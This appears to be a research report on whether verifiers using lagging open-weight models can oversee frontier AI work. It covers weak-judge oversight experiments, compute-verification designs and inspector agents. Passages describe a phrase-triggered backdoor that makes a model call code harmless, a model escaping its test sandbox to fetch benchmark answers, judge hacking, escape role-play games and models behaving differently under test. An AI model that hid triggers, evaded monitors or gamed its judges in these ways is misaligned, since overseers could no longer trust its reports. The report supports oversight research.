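How long a verifier would need to prepare a model is mostly a guess, but two cases give some idea. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, at most six and a half weeks after the model came out on 16 June. That assessment measured ability, and a search for hidden behaviour would probably take longer. The comparison for adaptation is K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced 99 days after K3. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training on top. A verifier would probably train its model far less, on narrower material, but it would have less experience. A quick check without adaptation might take one month, and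 full vetting followed by heavy adaptation might take five.

### A low and a high case

The table adds up the parts of the lag for a verifier that uses the best open-weight model. The low case is the day the verifier starts using a strong new model after a quick check. The high case is the day before it replaces a weaker model that took a long time to prepare. The middle case uses averages where available.

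| Part of the lag | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at release | 2 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 4 months (midpoint of Raschka's range) | 8 months (CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Vetting and adaptation | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months |
| Waiting for the next model | None | 1.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Internal lead | 1.5 months (Mythos Preview until its announcement) | 2.5 months | 3.5 months (Mythos Preview until Fable 5) |
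| **Total lag** | **4.5 months** | **10 months** | **20 months** |

If time horizons double every four months, the verifier's model can handle tasks about half as long as the developer's best model can in the low case, about a sixth as long in the middle case, and about 1/32 as long in the high case.

The best and worst cases are both unlikely, because each needs every part to go well or every part to go badly. A total of a year would not be unusual. The middle case comes to ten months, or 12 to 14 if the gap at release is CAISI's six to eight months instead of Raschka's four. For long, multi-step work, where the average gap is about six to ten months with waiting included, the total is between 10.5 and 14.5 months.

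A verifier that could use only American open-weight models would start from Ergo's gap of nearly six months and end up with a total lag of about a year. A new state-funded model would trail the public frontier by 11 to 21 months on average, and the internal lead alone would bring the total to roughly 13 to 24 months. A 20-month lag would be extreme for a verifier that downloads the best model it can find, but not for one that insists on a state-funded model.

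### Models that a verifier can't accept

These calculations assume that every party accepts the strongest open-weight model, which in late 2026 is Chinese. An American party might not accept it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, notes that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. A Chinese party could likewise object to an American model.

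A model's origin is becoming harder to define, however. Fortune (2026) reports that the American start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build Composer 2, its coding agent. Thinking Machines, another American company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. A party that rejected every model built with help from a Chinese one might have to reject some American models too. A rule based only on the country of the company releasing the weights would be simpler to apply, but it would not remove the influence of Chinese models.

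The stronger reason for distrust is that an open-weight developer may itself be subject to inspection. If Moonshot signed up to the rules and the verifier used a Kimi model to check its compliance, the company would have built the tool used to inspect it. Downloading the weights prevents the developer from seeing the verifier's requests or withdrawing the model, but the developer could already have trained the model to work normally until a particular phrase appears in some code, and then to report that the code is harmless. Tests would reveal such a backdoor only if they happened to include the phrase.

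Tests can miss a behaviour even if no one deliberately hid it. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese, at rates similar to DeepSeek's most censored model, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A tester who worked only in English would have missed the censorship. Other problems appear only when a model can take actions. Constantin reports that in August K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to look up a benchmark's answers online. A verifier's model would need tighter limits than that sandbox had, since it would work next to secret code.

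Size can also rule out a model. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up almost six terabytes at two bytes each, as for Llama 3.1. A neutral data centre could hold this, but a small verifier with a few machines probably could not run it uncompressed. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within a year. A verifier with that hardware would therefore start from a gap of up to a year, before adding the time for vetting and the internal lead.

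Licences are a smaller obstacle. K3's licence sets conditions for large companies that sell access to the model or build products on it, but TechInformed notes that these conditions don't apply to internal use. Passing the model's output to the parties might not count as internal use under the licence, but even then the conditions would bind a verifier only if it ran a commercial service above the licence's thresholds.

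### Skills that developers remove

An open-weight model can also lack the skills that a verifier needs most. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fear of AI-powered hacking. On Moonshot's private test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%. Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%, so the best general model wasn't the best at exploiting software flaws.

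The drop from 90.5% to 81% more than halved the odds of success, from about 9.5 to 4.3. Measured in log odds, Moonshot gave up about a quarter of the improvement it would otherwise have made over K3. That improvement took 99 days, so the drop was equivalent to losing about a month of Moonshot's own progress. This estimate relies on one company's private test, and scores near 100% make such comparisons imprecise.

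A month is a small loss, but other developers could remove more from their models. They have the most reason to remove skills that would help someone attack computers or build weapons, and an agreement is likely to restrict the same skills. A verifier that had to decide whether a new model helps people make biological weapons would gain little from a model whose developer had removed knowledge of how to make them.

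The verifier holds the weights, so it could train a removed skill back into the model. That would take time and require dangerous material, and the verifier would have to guard the resulting model closely. It could instead choose a different model for each job. The Decoder reports that K3's safeguards did not block exploit development in the joint British and American tests. A verifier could therefore keep K3 for hacking tests, but K3 is older and much weaker than K3.1 Pro, so V4.1-Flash looks like the better choice.

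### How much open-weight models owe to copying

Open-weight developers can train their models on closed models' answers, a technique called distillation. If distillation explains most of their success, closed developers could lengthen a verifier's lag by making their models harder to copy.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on the OLMo models at Ai2, has argued that distillation's role is large but shrinking. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, writes that much of the catching up is probably due to developers constantly distilling the strongest closed models. But he thinks having a strong model to distill from matters less now that companies rely mainly on reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a later article in his newsletter Interconnects, argues more firmly that distillation helps Chinese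 companies score well on benchmarks, but that new rules against it would not decide how far behind they are.

Moonshot's account of K3.1 Pro fits this view, since it attributes the model's gains to reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The company has an interest in saying so, but K3.1 Pro's coding scores are close to those of the best closed models, which would be hard to achieve by copying alone. There are other explanations too. Lambert points out that Chinese laboratories openly build on each other's work, while American companies share much less. According to Fortune, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that a shortage of computing power had forced the company to focus on basic research and efficiency.

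K3's weak results in hacking are some evidence for the other side. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 trailed so far behind American models at writing attacks. If closed models refuse to help with attacks, they produce few answers to copy. But K3's gap could have a simpler cause, such as less training on long tasks, since open-weight models generally trail by more on those.

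The effect of holding back a model depends on whether open-weight developers progress mainly by copying or through their own research. If they mainly copy and a company holds back a model for three extra months, they reach its level three months later, because they can't copy a model that outsiders can't use. The published gap stays the same and the total lag grows by three months. If they progress through their own research, the delay doesn't change when they reach the model's level, so the published gap shrinks by three months and the total lag stays the same. In that case, a shorter published gap could simply mean that closed developers were waiting longer before releasing their models.

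Both effects are probably present. Lambert expects the best open-weight models to stay six to nine months behind, and neither article estimates the lag without distillation. Blocking distillation would probably add some months to a verifier's lag in the fields where copying helps most, and less in other fields.

### If the releases stop

A verifier would be hurt more if a company stopped publishing its weights than if distillation were banned. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in mid-November 2026 without releasing the weights. Researchers had relied on the company's earlier Qwen models, and Lambert called Qwen the anchor of the Chinese open-model ecosystem. Moonshot, DeepSeek and others still publish their weights, so a verifier would not yet notice the loss.

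According to Interconnects, the main threat to open-weight models is a lack of money, because training models and giving them away is expensive. The article predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would run into funding difficulties first, possibly before the end of 2026, and that the effect on their models would show three to nine months later. Each alarming new closed model may also lead to calls for restrictions on open weights, as Claude Mythos did.

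The same article gives reasons to expect the supply of open-weight models to continue. It argues that a ban would not work in practice, because training a strong model costs little compared with running one for many customers, so if one country banned open models, another would eventually train and release them. Governments that don't want to depend on a few companies may also pay for open models, and the article expects American ones to become more competitive again from early 2027. This argument is more convincing for models somewhat behind the frontier than for the very best ones, which cost much more to train.

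Renting a closed model would not be a dependable substitute, because export controls could cut off a verifier's access in the middle of an inspection. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable and the restricted version of Mythos. It says American national security concerns may be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

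Developers cannot recall weights that a verifier has already downloaded, so if all releases stopped, the verifier could keep its last model indefinitely. But its total lag, ten months in the middle case, would grow to two years after 14 months.

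## How well weaker models judge stronger ones

In the middle case, a verifier's model is about ten months behind the best one a developer holds. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which a weaker model supervises or judges a stronger one. They usually describe the gap in model size or test scores, rarely in months, so a verifier has to convert it to months to apply their results. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight because they want oversight that keeps working as the overseen models improve. The overseer is the person or model doing the judging.

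### Training a strong model on a weak one's labels

The best-known early experiment was about training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, first taught a small model a task using correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the gap that the larger model, the student, recovers:

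share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, it has recovered half of the gap.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much training computation as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of a text, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students could recover over 40% when the supervisor and student were close in strength, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. When predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close.

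Burns and colleagues found ways to raise some of these figures. On the language tasks, they added a training term that rewarded the student for sticking to its own confident answers. This raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student. In chess, training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before, also helped. Neither method worked on every task.

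These results are more encouraging for training than for inspection. The student probably did well because it could already do much of the task and needed the labels only to show which task to do. The supervisor got no better, so a verifier using it to judge answers would still get a weak model's judgments. The method could help if a developer let the verifier train a copy of its model, as the evaluations bot that Scher and Thiergart propose might do. In a later variant, *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model writes criticisms instead of labels, and the strong model improves over successive rounds. This variant relies on the idea that a weak model may be able to criticise part of an answer even when it can't judge the whole.

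### Weak judges and debates

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested judging directly in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They gave a judge questions with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. In some trials the judge answered alone. In others it first questioned a "consultant", a copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro that argued for one answer, or read a debate in which two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open-weight model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The researchers used 128 questions from each of nine tasks.

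Judges did better after a debate than after a consultation on every kind of task, but they did not always do better than when answering alone. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the source text, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. On tasks where judges and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 gained a little, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's small gain could have been chance. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than without one, probably because it was too weak to follow the arguments.

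On the reading tasks, every judge did best when it could read the source text itself. Even Gemma 7B did better with the text than with a debate about it. A verifier therefore gains more from direct access to the records than from a stronger model's account of them.

In the most worrying result, a strong model acting as a consultant chose which answer to defend, and the weaker judge found it about equally convincing whether that answer was right or wrong. A developer's model explaining its own work to a verifier would be in much the same position as the consultant. Judges caught more of the strong model's mistakes when a second copy argued the opposing side, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

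### Measuring oversight as a game

Four judges are too few to show how oversight changes with the size of the gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used 14 models, each of which played both overseer and overseen in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy among them. The overseer plays the villagers.
- In Debate, the overseer reads a debate between two models and picks the side it thinks is right.
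- In Backdoor Code, the overseen model hides a flaw in a working program. The flaw must pass the program's normal tests, produce a wrong output on an input the model chooses, and escape the overseer's notice.
- In Wargames, the overseen model role-plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, while the overseer role-plays its monitor. A third model narrates and decides who won.

Engels and colleagues scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has rating G and the overseen model has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is

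p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Two players with equal ratings have an even chance of winning, and a player rated 400 points higher wins ten games out of eleven. Each model received one rating as the overseer and another as the model being overseen, both fitted to its results. Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, provided the measure of general ability. The models' Arena ratings ranged from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o.

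They expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some threshold, a model can't play properly, and a little more ability doesn't help. Above it, skill rises in a straight line with general ability. Past a second threshold, the model already plays as well as the game allows, so skill is flat again. They saw all three stages in a simple counting game, where the best models had found the winning strategy and couldn't improve further.

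On the sloping part, suppose the overseer has general ability x and the overseen model is D points stronger. The difference between their ratings in the game is then

G − H = a + (m − k)x − kD

Here m is how fast oversight skill rises with general ability, k is how fast the overseen model's skill rises, and a is a constant that depends on the game. The gap reduces the overseer's advantage by kD points, so it matters more in games where extra ability helps the overseen model more. If a verifier keeps the same gap while both sides improve, oversight gets easier when m is larger than k and harder when it is smaller.

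| Game | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Overseen model's skill as general ability rises | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the overseen model's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The judge's 51.7% success rate in Debate is barely above the 50% it would get by picking a side at random, though it looks far better than the results for the other games.

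The success rates also assume a favourable procedure. A trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on up to the strongest model. Every step has to succeed, and Engels and colleagues picked the number of steps that worked best for each game. The benefit of adding steps can be small. Suppose that m and k both equal one, and that direct oversight across a 500-point gap leaves the overseer 300 points behind in the game. The overseer then succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps of 250 points, each step succeeds 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. With three steps, the overall rate falls to 16%.

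A 400-point gap is also larger than any tested. The strongest and weakest models were 274 points apart, so the figures come from extending the fitted lines. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest models did not win significantly more than 50% of the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% describes attackers that nobody had tested. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot. Their win rate should therefore level off once nearly every backdoor works, which would make 10% too pessimistic, unless stronger models also write subtler backdoors.

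The Wargames figure probably has little to do with the gap. The overseen model's skill hardly rose with general ability, so k is close to zero and the gap barely reduces the overseer's chance of winning. The overseer loses mainly because the game favours the escaping AI from the start.

### When judge and judged make the same mistakes

A rating treats skill at oversight as a single number, but a judge can also fail because it shares the other model's errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of how alike two models are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. They agree on 82% by luck, so the measure counts only agreement beyond that:

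similarity = (observed agreement − agreement by luck) / (1 − agreement by luck)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.5. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each option.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 hard exam questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The bias remained after they controlled for the marked models' actual accuracy, though it was weaker for the larger judges.

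A verifier with one judge might therefore go easier on some developers than on others. Open-weight developers train partly on closed models' answers, which may increase the resemblance, but Goel and colleagues did not test that. They compared 130 models and found that mistakes become more alike as models improve. But they compared models of similar ability from different developers, so their finding is weak evidence about how many errors a year-old judge shares with a new model.

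Judges with the same overall score can also differ in what they overlook. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) compares judges on several kinds of error and finds that overall accuracy doesn't predict how well a judge notices omissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro are close in general ability but differed sharply in how well they spotted claims that went beyond the evidence. A verifier reading a developer's safety case would need to catch both kinds of error.

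### Checking an answer without being able to produce it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) is the closest test to a verifier's situation. Weaker judges decided whether a stronger model's answers were correct on competitive programming problems and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which a program can mark. In one set-up, the strong model only argued for its answer. In the other, a second copy of it acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. The judges were scored by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

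| Strong model | Judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Judge's gain from a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | None |
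| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | None |

Opus 4.5 came out only about ten weeks before Opus 4.6 but solved fewer than half as many puzzles. It could still make good use of a critic, and so could Gemini 3 Flash, which solved one puzzle in eight. The size of the gap between a judge and the model it judges doesn't explain which judges gained from a critic. Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-20B each solved about nine percentage points fewer of the programming problems than the model they judged, but only Qwen3.5-35B gained.

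Elasky and colleagues' explanation is that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just repeating it. The three judges that gained usually worked through the problem themselves. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B did so in 67–82% of its correct verdicts, but with one it did so in only 16–31%. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions might not hold for work that a program can't grade. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first comment rather than from further rounds of argument.

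Checking was also easier than solving. Models that solved 60–74% of the tasks judged 76–91% of the answers correctly. But *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) shows that, for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this advantage depends on the subject. The paper measures judging with AUC, the chance that a judge rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 means guessing.

| Subject | Questions the judge can solve | AUC as a judge |
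|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14% | 0.45 |
| Factual questions | 35% | 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science | 37% | 0.48 |

The judge was about as good at answering science questions as factual ones, but it could judge only the factual answers. A likely reason is that seeing a correct fact helps a model recognise it, while checking a derivation means redoing most of it. The puzzles are more like the factual questions, because each comes with solved examples that a judge can test a proposed rule against. Gemini 3 Flash and the DeepSeek model solved similarly few problems in their weakest subjects, but only one of them had something to check against. That model also had a critic, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having something to check against.

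When checking an answer does require redoing the work, a judge fails on the items it can't solve itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models judge less accurately on the requests where they could not improve a faulty answer on their own.

### Why some judgements decline slowly and others collapse

These results suggest that a judge's accuracy declines slowly when it can break the question into pieces it can handle. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI agents, models that carry out tasks by taking actions. In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris within $800 and says that if the trip involves a flight, the hotel booking must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. A model that reads the whole record may see that the total is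 under budget but miss the date mismatch. In FormalJudge, the model only extracts the facts, such as the two dates and the two prices, and writes the rules in a formal language. A conventional program then checks whether the facts satisfy the rules.

With this method, a judge with 7 billion parameters was more than 90% accurate at detecting when agents with up to 72 billion had made up results. Judges without it got worse as the agents got stronger. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 62% of the records of a 7-billion-parameter agent and 57% of those of a 72-billion-parameter one, even though Opus 4.5 is much stronger than both. But these percentages measure agreement with a panel of three frontier models, which can be wrong, and Opus 4.5 was on the panel. The method is also limited to rules that someone can express as facts in a record. For example, it can check that a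 hotel booking starts on the day of arrival, but not that a research plan doesn't advance general capabilities.

A judgement can also stay accurate when the stronger model is only better, but fail when it works in a new way. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method for estimating a new model's ability from tasks that are too easy to separate it from older ones. A judge compares the new model's solutions with those of models of known ability from the previous six months. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that the new model was as good as the average older one. The error didn't grow as new models pulled further ahead of the strongest older one. For coding, the method also worked on six closed models whose reasoning was hidden, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

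Judges from late 2024 badly underestimated the mathematical ability of the first models trained to reason at length, which appeared in early 2025. The error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for ordinary models released in the same months. Deleting the reasoning from the records only roughly halved the error. A longer lag makes this kind of failure more likely for a verifier, because developers have had more time to change how they train models. The judge's estimates would be too low, and it would give no sign that anything was wrong.

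Some questions hardly depend on the capability gap between the judge and the model it judges. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that a judge that only has to detect whether behaviour changed between two versions of a model can be weaker than both, since its errors affect the two measurements equally and cancel out. The judge still can't detect a change that lies entirely in its blind spots, and the approach fails if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

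### Limits of the evidence

Most of the judged models were small or are now old. Kenton et al. used models from 2024 or earlier, Goel et al. tested mostly open-weight models of that period, and the strongest model in the oversight games was a version of GPT-4o. Elasky et al. and Zhou et al. included models that were near the frontier in early 2026, but their tasks are much shorter than the projects a verifier would inspect.

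The scales also measure different things. Ten times the odds is 400 points on Chatbot Arena and about 419 on CAISI's scale, but Arena's odds are of winning a vote on which answer people prefer, and CAISI's are of solving a task. A model can become much better at hard tasks while people notice little difference in its answers to everyday questions. A verifier therefore can't use its gap on CAISI's scale to find its success rate from the oversight game results.

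Most of the judged models were also not trying to mislead anyone. In the debates and games, researchers told models to argue for a wrong answer or hide a flaw, but did not train them to succeed at it. Training against a judge can make its verdicts much less reliable. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, rewarded very small models whenever a judge accepted their answers to school mathematics problems. With one judge, the share of answers accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. How thoroughly a model fooled its judge was more clearly related to the judge's skill than to the gap between them, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two causes. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the results are only limited evidence about weaker judges.

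### What a one-year gap would probably do

Google's models give a rough conversion from Arena points to months for the period that Engels and colleagues covered. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in February 2025, is rated 225 points above the first Gemini Pro, released in December 2023. That is about 190 points a year, so a 400-point gap represents about two years of progress at that pace. A one-year gap falls within the range that Engels and colleagues tested, where overseers still won about half of the Backdoor Code games in the hardest pairings.

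Progress has been faster since then. If Arena ratings now rise twice as fast, a one-year lag means a gap of nearly 400 points, and the low success rates in the table apply. A verifier a year behind might catch between one in ten and one in two of the flaws that a stronger model has deliberately hidden. If the stronger model was trained to evade the judge, the rate could fall below one in ten.

Ordinary mistakes are different. By the conversion from CAISI's scores, a model a year behind still solves most of the tasks that the frontier model almost always solves, but very few of those that the frontier model solves half the time. On the easy tasks, the verifier's model should remain a fairly good judge, since checking is usually no harder than solving. On the hard tasks, it will probably still be useful if the answer can be tested against something, such as worked examples or a precise rule,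 especially with a good critic. If checking means redoing the work, as in much mathematics and probably much research, a verifier should assume that its model's judgments are no better than guesses.

The uncertainty is large partly because none of these experiments measured the gap as a length of time, which is what a verifier needs to know. A fairly simple experiment could do this. Researchers could have the best open-weight model from each of the past eight quarters judge the same recent work by a frontier model, including some with planted violations, and plot accuracy against the judge's age. The weights are already public, so most of the effort would go into preparing realistic material with known answers.

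## Which checks survive a lag and where blind spots appear

Some of a verifier's tasks need no AI judgement, so a lag does no harm. In others, a weaker model makes more mistakes, and the verifier can make up for some of them by checking more material. The worst failures come from blind spots, which are properties of a frontier system that the verifier's own models give it no means of noticing.

### Checks with a fixed answer

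A verifier can confirm that a developer ran what it declared by repeating part of the computation. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) working paper, June 2026) describes how two rival states could do this. Devices on a data centre's network cables record everything that enters or leaves a group of AI chips. They send the verifier only hashes, which are cryptographic commitments like those in the Oxford Martin scheme, while the developer keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to bring the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre, where computers repeat the declared work and compare the results. The developer, the verifier and a third party each supply a computer they trust, and no verdict leaves the room unless all three computers agree.

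The fast chips needed for this work may come from a country that one side distrusts. In Cankaya's design, a simple trusted computer sends these chips only the inputs and withholds the claimed result. The chips can't copy a result they never received, so they can pass the check only by doing the computation.

Repeating a computation exactly takes some care, because AI chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya argues that the developer only has to record the type of chip, the model's weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips handled together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Training is harder to repeat than ordinary use, because each step starts from the result of the one before, and the developer would have to save many copies of the half-trained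 model.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a more forgiving test. The verifier picks an output at random, and the developer has to show that a permitted computation predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less information from undeclared work the developer could hide in its outputs.

The verifier doesn't need to repeat much. If a fraction p of the records is false and it checks n of them at random, its chance of finding at least one false record is

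P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding a false one, however large the data centre is.

None of these steps needs an AI model's judgement, so a verifier two years behind could carry them out as well as one with a frontier model. The same is true of checking that a model in use is on an approved list, but deciding whether a new model belongs on that list takes judgement.

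Recomputation covers only the chips the verifier knows about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a research ban, but a stronger AI model would do little to help find them.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Some mathematical claims also have a fixed answer, and a case from November 2026 shows how much that helps. Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, encryption methods based on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting these methods because they should resist future quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack that a quantum computer could run, and the other three support the security of lattice methods. Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found the results.

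Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Anyone can run that check, however old their AI models are. The check confirms that each proof establishes its formal statement, the theorem as written in code.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. According to Martin, only AI models have made that comparison for the lattice papers. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a post on Richard DeMillo's blog, stresses the gap between a formally correct proof and the published claims about it.

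It is easier to check that a formal statement matches the intended theorem when the theorem is old. When agents at Anthropic wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that their statement matched the one in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean. A new result has no earlier entry to match, so the verifier must judge whether the statement is correct, and a lagging verifier may be worse at this than the model that wrote the proof.

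Working out what the attack meant for encryption that people use also took judgement. On 16 November Anthropic showed the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of cryptographers, which published its assessment two weeks later. For a fixed number of structured blocks in the lattice, the number of operations the attack needs grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the size of each block. This is much slower growth than cryptographers had believed. But the two US standards built on such lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep n at 256 and gain security by adding blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even their weakest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which is impractical.

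The panel used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost. It doesn't name the models, so we can't tell from this case whether year-old ones would have been good enough.

A lagging verifier could have checked these proofs alone, and with expert help it could probably have judged what they meant. But it couldn't have found the attack and wouldn't have known to ask about it, so it would have depended on Anthropic's decision to share the results. In the two weeks before publication, most outsiders had only rumours, including a false one that someone had broken RSA, an older and widely used encryption method. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) reports that other, still unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the US National Security Agency's advice to change encryption methods.

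### Reading code and logs for undeclared work

A declared computation can be genuine and still break the rules. Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is a developer secretly running an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Because the model is approved and the arithmetic is correct, the verifier has to read the content to catch the violation.

In MIRI's design, inspector agents would do this job. These are AI models that would read the data inside the sealed room and report only whether it obeys the rules. Cankaya describes two early examples. In the first, Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Claude that reads a record of chip activity, such as power use and temperature, and gives a verdict, a confidence level and the signals that led to the verdict. It told training apart from ordinary use and estimated the model's size. In the second, Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads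 private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", which limits how much it can leak.

Telling training from ordinary use is one of the easier tasks, and a year-old model could probably do it. Recognising forbidden research in thousands of pages of code is much harder. To see what a lag does there, suppose that the inspector recognises a violation with probability s when it reads one. The verifier's chance of catching at least one is then

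P = 1 − (1 − ps)^n

The table assumes that one record in a thousand contains a violation and that the inspector wrongly flags one innocent record in a hundred.

| Chance of recognising a violation | Records to read for a 95% chance of a catch | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 30 |
| 50% | 6,000 | 60 |
| 10% | 30,000 | 300 |
| 0% | No number is enough | Any number |

A verifier with a weak inspector can therefore reach the same chance of catching a violation by reading more, if the inspector's misses are unrelated to each other. Reading more doesn't help with a blind spot, where the inspector misses every violation of a certain type, as in the bottom row.

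Reading more also brings more false alarms. In each of the first three rows the inspector finds about three real violations, but the weakest inspector also raises about 300 false alarms. Cankaya's design relies on the risk of a single detection to deter a developer that wants to cheat in secret, and that works only if an alarm usually means cheating. A developer could make its violations resemble the innocent work that triggers false alarms, then wait for the verifier to start ignoring such alarms. Each alarm may also oblige an honest developer to reveal more of its secrets.

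Cankaya recognises the problem. He wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms before they rely on it, and to agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that would establish whether an alarm came from a technical error or deliberate cheating. He doesn't specify the steps. They would be easiest to design for a mismatched hash, which has a limited number of causes. They would be much harder to design for an inspector's opinion about the purpose of some code, because the two sides might never agree on whether the opinion was right.

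UK AISI faced the same trade-off when it built a monitor to find models cheating in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. It treats the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds.

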